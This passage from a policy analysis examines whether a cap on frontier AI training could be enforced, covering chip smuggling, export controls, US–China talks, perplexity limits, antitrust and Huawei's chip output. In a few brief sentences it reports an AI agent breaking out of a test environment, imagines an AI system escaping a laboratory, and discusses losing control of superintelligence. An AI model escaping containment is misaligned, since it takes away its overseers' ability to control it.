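These figures agree, but they are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its model of the dealer market on the CNAS method.

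The largest unknown is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a middle value of about 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling and 2.8 million if they had found 10 percent, before any discount for false allegations or for chips that never arrived.

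Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald identifies the reported buyer as a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total. In the other case, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, the alleged total falls to about 170,000.

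Both buyers ordered far more chips than they seemed able to use, and a register of chips and their locations ought to expose that mismatch quickly. Checking can also be slow, as in the Megaspeed dispute, where the count from Nvidia's late 2025 audit was still contested in November 2026.

Customs records can help detect smuggling without relying on confessions. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, it would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

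Nanos and colleagues found a larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests many were AI servers.

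Some routes around the controls are more ordinary. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records to show that universities have been buying restricted Nvidia chips. The United States even investigated TSMC, the narrowest point in the chain, for its role in making chips for Huawei (CNAS 2025). BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the November rule left factories fewer ways to do so. Inspectors enforcing a cap on AI training would need a similar presumption, because a factory can know every detail of a design and still not know who is behind the order.

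Poor enforcement explains part of the leakage. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even as the agency took on the chip rules and new controls on Russia. The smuggling record is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded inspectorate could achieve. It does show that chips leak when a few designers sell through many more server builders and cloud companies that nobody watches closely.

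### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could use the same chips without smuggling them, by legally renting them in Malaysia or Singapore from a non-Chinese owner. The licence requirement had covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 2023, as BIS restated in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies could also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

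An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that rented foreign data centres provide roughly 30 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total. This roughly fits the other estimates, since if 30 percent is rented and a third of the rest is smuggled, the two add up to 53 percent.

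The November rule had effects before its deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Tencent's president told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

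This speed is encouraging for a cap. BIS did not have to inspect those data centres to stop their growth, because manufacturers and lenders did not want to risk breaking American law. But Washington took four years to close a gap that its own companies profited from. The administration was still trying to promote American AI overseas when it announced the rule (Wright, 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips*). A bill on remote access had already passed the House of Representatives, according to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*).

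### How Beijing has responded

China has used its own chokepoints in return. It required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it also began requiring licences for seven rare earths.

That autumn, the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on its blacklists. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely resembling the American rules on foreign products. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The United States did so through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

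China did much better here than the Netherlands had, and Dylan's conditions suggest why. American companies could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths, the loss would have hurt the United States at least as much as China, and Beijing was willing to keep escalating. The pause is also the closest the two rivals have come to agreeing to limit their use of chokepoints. It covered trade measures, not AI training, and both sides kept the power to resume them.

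Beijing has meanwhile tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. It urges companies to buy Chinese ones, and Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole supply chain, including chip design software. In July 2026, the commerce ministry was reported to be considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign chip manufacturers such as TSMC. *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) describes this ban, and limits on exporting AI models and training data, as only possibilities.

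American rules already stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so a wider ban would hurt China less in AI chips than in other kinds. This matters for enforcing a cap on AI training, because the threat of losing TSMC works only against a country that uses it.

### Do the controls preserve the chokepoints or use them up?

Supporters of the controls can cite evidence that they have slowed China's chip-making. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that restrictions on equipment have held SMIC to an older manufacturing process, and that Huawei's output would fall further behind Nvidia's through 2027 even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, similarly expect the controls to block Huawei's main ways of growing. On this reading, the controls have prolonged the concentration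 of chip-making that a cap on AI training depends on.

The opposing argument is that each use of a chokepoint gives the target another reason to get rid of it. Kok and colleagues report that Chinese companies once treated home-grown chips as a back-up plan and now treat them as a priority. Chatham House concludes that chips can no longer be seen as a permanent chokepoint, because developers are learning to do more with less hardware and smugglers are finding ways round the rules. If that is right, Washington is gaining a temporary lead by using up leverage it could have used to enforce a mutual limit.

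The Institute for Progress disputes a central step in this argument, that selling China more American chips would slow China's own chip industry. It argues that Huawei would lose few sales to Nvidia because it cannot meet the demand it already has, and that Beijing would probably reserve part of the market for Chinese firms anyway. Beijing has since held back H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to sell, which supports the second point.

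China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. The controls may have sped up that effort, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them. New factories and machines take years to produce results, so Huawei's small share of output today is weak evidence that the controls did not speed it up.

Export controls on chipmaking machines protect the chokepoint much more than controls on finished chips. China can't quickly copy the machines, and each year without them delays every factory that would have used them. Controls on chips mostly determine who has compute now, and they give companies with money a strong reason to smuggle chips, rent them or buy Chinese ones. Someone who cared only about keeping a future cap enforceable would probably keep the controls on machines and be much more willing to trade away those on chips.

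The damage to trust may outlast any effect on technology. The game-theory argument for a chip club relies on Beijing believing that complying would get it chips. Since 2022 Washington has approved the H20, blocked it and approved it again, forbidden the H200 then allowed it, and allowed rented compute then restricted it. None of these changes depended on how China trained its models. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore whom Kok and colleagues interviewed, thinks China has learned not to rely on the goodwill of American executives. A promise of chips would probably be worth less to Beijing now than in 2022, though Chinese companies still want them badly enough to pay smugglers up to twice the list price.

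### What denial cannot test

The controls show that supplier states can act together for years, and that the largest one can make a new restriction have practical effects within weeks. They are weaker evidence of how much evasion a training cap would face. Smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the world's stock, which a government that wants to stay ahead can tolerate. But an eighth of those smuggled chips, gathered in one place, could be used to exceed even a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year.

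The controls also helped to create that hidden stock. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the police have had no reason to look for them. If Beijing joined a cap and wanted it to work, it could make selling undeclared chips a crime and offer owners an amnesty, and legal supply would remove most of the profit from smuggling. The record therefore probably overstates how many chips would leak under a cap that China meant to keep. It may understate the leakage if China meant to cheat, because a government can hide chips better than a dealer can. CSIS suggests that large clusters could sit inside aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out.

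Most importantly, no supplier state has yet had to limit its own training. American companies lost sales in China, but the controls were meant to preserve an American lead, and a cap would require Washington to give up that lead. If the United States cheated on a cap, the Netherlands would be in a poor position to punish it. Taiwan could do more immediate harm by closing TSMC's packaging lines, but it depends on American weapons for its defence, so it would struggle to meet Dylan's condition about escalation. Of the states with something to withhold, only China has clearly made Washington back down, by withholding minerals.

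## Whether the few governments and AI companies have cooperated so far

By early December 2026 there was no cap on frontier training, though one could start with two governments and would bind about eleven companies. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, while OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing limits that companies could adopt themselves.

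### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, with more than 25 other governments |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI and issue no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
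| February 2025 | China signs the statement of an AI summit in Paris, and the United States refuses |
| September 2025 | An American official tells the UN Security Council that Washington rejects central control of AI by international bodies |
| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | The US Treasury Secretary announces the launch of the dialogue |

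By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China formally recognised the danger that a cap on training would address, that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not oblige them to limit anything. Their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons rules out one use of AI, but they probably gave up little by agreeing to it, and neither can check that the other is complying.

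The 2026 talks between China and the US grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during economic consultations a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. At the summit, the two leaders extended a trade truce by two months and discussed rare earths, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs.

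The American and Chinese governments described their AI agreement in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense of machines far more capable than people. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement does not use it. Both statements describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits on training.

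*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative as confirming "no specific new AI developments". On regulating advanced AI, Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the American announcement of 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

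The incident channel could still help with a later cap. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could use the channel to explain what had happened before Washington took it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give anything up or let inspectors in, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that a government would accept a cap.

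### What the companies have proposed

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, the one kind of promise that a company can keep without anybody else's consent. More than 1,000 people later signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that the organisers cited this decision among their reasons. The decision does not prove that Anthropic had stopped worrying about the danger, since in Gan's model of racing companies one firm's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

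OpenAI moved towards collective limits in 2026. The Decoder reports that in June its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development, in *Built for broad benefit*. In September the company admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has also called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

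On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

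They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so they left out both the chance of detection and the punishment in the cheating inequality. They did point to one sacrifice by the company, which halted work on its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of a test environment.

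### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Suppose a model predicts a four-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the "pretraining loss" that researchers usually report.

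In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) makes the case for perplexity as a measure. He argues that better prediction is the key to progress in AI, because most other techniques draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict. He published OpenAI's scores even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Under his proposal, developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

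Those scores show how quickly a company could reach a fixed limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the 13 models that OpenAI disclosed. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company whose best model was 0.05 short of a limit would need about four months to reach it at the new pace, compared with more than two years at the old one.

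Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he doubted that loss would make a good limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, developers reward a model for good answers, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems.

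A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports Kaplan's point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Companies could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, so a limit might delay progress and then release it all at once.

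In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability grew 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a year under a perplexity limit would still bring about six months of ordinary progress, and perhaps nine. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, and companies that could improve their models in no other way might put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

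Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. They point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so look much weaker than it was. They also note that Pachocki himself named several weaknesses, including that scores from different companies are hard to compare.

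That last weakness may be the worst for a limit that has to hold between rivals. OpenAI calculated its scores on text from its own codebase, which its competitors do not have. A shared test text would have to stay secret, because companies could otherwise train on it. Someone would also have to run each company's unreleased model to get a score, whereas an inspector can put an upper bound on training compute by counting chips. The concentration of chip supply therefore does little to help enforce a perplexity limit. A ceiling on total FLOP would also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out.

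### Why companies may not be allowed to agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat a plain deal to fix prices or cut output as illegal whatever its purpose. The market experiments studied this kind of collusion, and in them pairs of firms limited production more than groups of four did. A few companies may keep to a limit on AI training more easily than many would, but for the same reason regulators watch markets with few firms more closely.

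Good intentions are not much of a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s an American society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take that argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Agreeing on common testing standards, as many industries do, would be legally safer.

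The Associated Press reports that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Plaintiffs in such cases have to show that an agreement existed, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

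In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about a formal exemption. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose whom to ask, so the answers don't establish a legal consensus.

The legal risk grows as an agreement becomes more enforceable. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits individually, which looks more like a set of separate decisions than a contract. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on the limits. If the companies then inspected one another's models and punished whoever broke the limits, the agreement would be much stronger but would also look much more like a cartel.

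A law would remove most of this antitrust problem. If Congress capped training compute, American companies that stopped at the cap would be obeying the law and would not need each other's promises. Antitrust law can therefore help explain why companies have no binding limit among themselves, but not why their governments have not set one.

### The trust-dilemma argument

The two governments may not think a limit is worth having, or they may want one but not trust each other to keep it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that well-informed governments would want a limit, so the main thing left to establish would be trust.

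Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. These people believe that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to end democracy at home.

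They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, or two-player stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. This table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the row state's payoff first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability x. Holding back is then worth 10x on average, and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Holding back is better when x is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement, and that it might need little enforcement beyond the fear of the conflict a race would bring.

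That result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. The next table changes only that payoff.

| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The result also depends on the payoff for losing. Katzke and Futerman give being left behind a payoff of 0, almost as good as the 1 for a mutual race, which is odd if the winner gains total military dominance. If being left behind were worth −8, the confidence each side needs that the other will cooperate would rise from 11 to 53 percent.

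People who favour racing would dispute the ranking. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs their view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. It quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned that in such a race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The earlier model of pre-emption under shared catastrophic risk also ends with both players racing.

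Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing. They doubt that a leader could stay far enough ahead to dominate everyone, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They therefore lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and the value of a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with these values, any doubt about the rival would favour racing, because a government would lose nothing by racing if its rival held back and would do better by racing if its rival raced.

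Their other, stronger argument is that a government that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it can't treat the rival's choice as fixed. They take no position on what a government should do if its rival will race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why the number of rivals matters. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that cut China's chance to 6 percent would reverse the decision. But if a second rival also had an independent 6 percent chance, the combined risk would be nearly 12 percent, and the United States would build after all.

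Even governments that want a limit may be unable to check it safely. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often see enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this work, admit that this problem would probably defeat arms control for AI in general, since armies and hospitals will use similar systems. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and inspectors could avoid military secrets if governments kept military AI elsewhere. They concede that cheaper or more widely distributed training would weaken this argument.

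### Unwilling or distrustful?

The US government's actions so far look more like unwillingness to accept a cap on AI training than distrust of China. A government that wanted a cap but expected China to cheat would probably ask for inspections. The Trump administration has instead rejected international control, declined new regulation and used export controls to keep the American lead. Katzke and Futerman call political will a more important barrier than verification technology. Their game-theoretic model assumes that leaders believe a race would be disastrous, but the administration's conduct suggests that it does not, or that it thinks the United States could win safely.

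China's motives are harder to judge. Beijing has signed more statements, and Xi speaks of human control, but China could favour a cap without being very afraid of AI, because an equal ceiling would constrain it less than the United States. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build human-level AI. China may have less to give up than Washington assumes, but Washington has not tested this by offering a cap with inspections.

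For the companies, distrust is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that unchecked self-improvement would be dangerous. OpenAI complains that cautious laboratories fall behind, and both companies have given rivals data that they would normally keep secret. But a proposal without a numerical limit commits them to very little, and calling for shared rules can put off restraint until everyone else agrees. Accepting a specific ceiling and letting outsiders check it would be better evidence of either company's sincerity.

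OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want something similar and to be willing to share figures, but they have not settled what to measure, so their disagreement over perplexity has little to do with either motive. A compute cap would give them a simpler measure, but they would need their governments to enforce it. Altman and Brockman observe in their November proposal that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. As long as governments see AI mainly that way, companies that want a binding limit will have trouble getting one.

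## How fast chip-making ability is spreading

No government is close to signing a cap on AI training, so enforcement will depend on the state of the chip industry when some of them are. The industry could become less concentrated if today's firms build plants in more countries, or if a country learns to make AI chips without those firms.

### More plants or more makers

TSMC now makes chips in Arizona, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new memory plants by 2030, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would have more places to visit, but the same few companies would run them. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make logic chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. Even if that number doubled and each plant needed twenty inspectors, fewer than a thousand inspectors could cover them all.

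New plants change which governments can shut down chip production. If the United States one day did every step at home, from logic to memory to packaging, Taiwan and South Korea would find it much harder to stop an American violation of training limits by withholding supplies. That is some way off, since nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan.

A country that can make its own logic and memory chips and package them is a bigger problem for enforcement, because outsiders have nothing to withhold from it, however few firms supply the rest of the world. China has come closest to doing this.

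### Whose parts are in Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, which are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is 6 percent of Nvidia's.

Much of that output still depends on foreign memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the 2026 mix. The last column applies Epoch's performance ratios to the number of chips.

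| Chip | Number | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Roughly two-fifths of the computing power therefore depends on foreign memory, and the stockpile of that memory should run out this year. Some of the logic chips are foreign too. A teardown of a Huawei 910C found some made by TSMC, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

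This matters for reading the evidence from Horinger, Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power, and then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They arrive at 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. (This is below the 100,000 mentioned earlier because their 7 percent refers to a lower figure for Colossus 2, about 1.1 million.)

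At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent, Horinger could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a year. But it is poor evidence of what China could build alone, because it consists almost entirely of 910Cs. The next building may be better evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will open in early 2028 with Ascend 950s and bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

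### Why the chips are slower

Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and roughly a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei's software is less mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider.

The main cause is transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times to draw fine patterns, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone.

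Errors matter because one defect can ruin a chip. If defects land at random, the share of chips without one (the yield) is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI illustrates this with an assumed yield of 70 percent for a Huawei phone chip of 1.37 square centimetres, which implies D = 0.26. At that rate only 12 percent of 8-square-centimetre chips would work. Huawei cut the area of each logic chip from about 6.65 square centimetres in the 910C to about 4 in the 950, which on the same assumption would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. These are not measurements of SMIC's yields, and designers can often switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.

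Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. If both layers have to work, stacking cuts a 70 percent yield per layer to 49 percent for the pair, and a 12 percent yield to about 1 percent. Huawei is therefore starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

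American export controls don't cover most of the machines for joining two layers. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. This is a gap for governments that want to keep the supply chain narrow, although the controls already cover some of the steps needed for stacks of three or more layers.

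In September 2026, Huawei presented a faster roadmap that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips. Somala and Bye take this roadmap into account but still think Huawei will almost certainly fail to close the gap, and will stay about four years behind until 2030.

### Memory up to 2030

In the near term, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than its supply of logic chips does. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 for the end of 2026 and 100,000 for 2028. On those forecasts, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, around 1 percent of what Nvidia would make.

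Epoch AI splits the gap in output into two factors, the usable memory each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

Memory will therefore probably stop being China's tightest chokepoint within a few years, and outsiders' leverage would then depend more on lithography, which limits production of logic chips. These figures count only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall to 65 percent by 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers take more, so China's total could be about 50 percent higher.

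Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese firms process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is even more confident, arguing that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total for 2026, which is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. It fits better if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM.

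### Lithography

James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers outsell the American firm KLA in machines that etch and deposit material, but that their lithography output is stuck at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

Those five are DUV immersion machines, a type SMIC currently buys from abroad. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered them in the summer of 2026 and that chip factories are now testing whether they work reliably. The programme is for 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind what SMIC already makes on ASML's machines. The more ambitious tools may not be fully Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing their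 machines into SMIC, and that the flagship model uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML.

China is further from having its own EUV machines. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing them, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A prototype exists, but James says it has made no chips. Jo (2026) is also sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

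A start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source the same month. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts, so a 15-watt source would need about thirty times as long to deliver the same dose of light to a wafer. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production, which would be between late 2029 and late 2031. The company claims that 90 percent of the source is Chinese, but the remaining 10 percent could delay production. A complete machine also needs mirrors, wafer stages and years of testing in a factory. Epoch AI's forecast that Chinese EUV machines will arrive after 2030 looks reasonable, and perhaps a little optimistic.

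### Running models and training them

A cap limits training, so it matters whether Chinese chips can train large models or only run them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Running models on Chinese chips has gone much better than training them. The South China Morning Post reports that Huawei announced its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems could run DeepSeek's V4, but that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. By December 2026, DeepSeek was saying that Ascend 950s handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

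The gap in training may be closing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If those chips are about as fast as the 910C, the cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in roughly eleven weeks. Huawei is also moving Nvidia's customers to its own chips, which gives it more users to find faults in its software, and Nvidia's software became so good in the same way.

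### How long the supply stays narrow

The answer depends on what a cap needs the chokepoints to prevent.

| What China would have to do | When it could probably do it |
|---|---|
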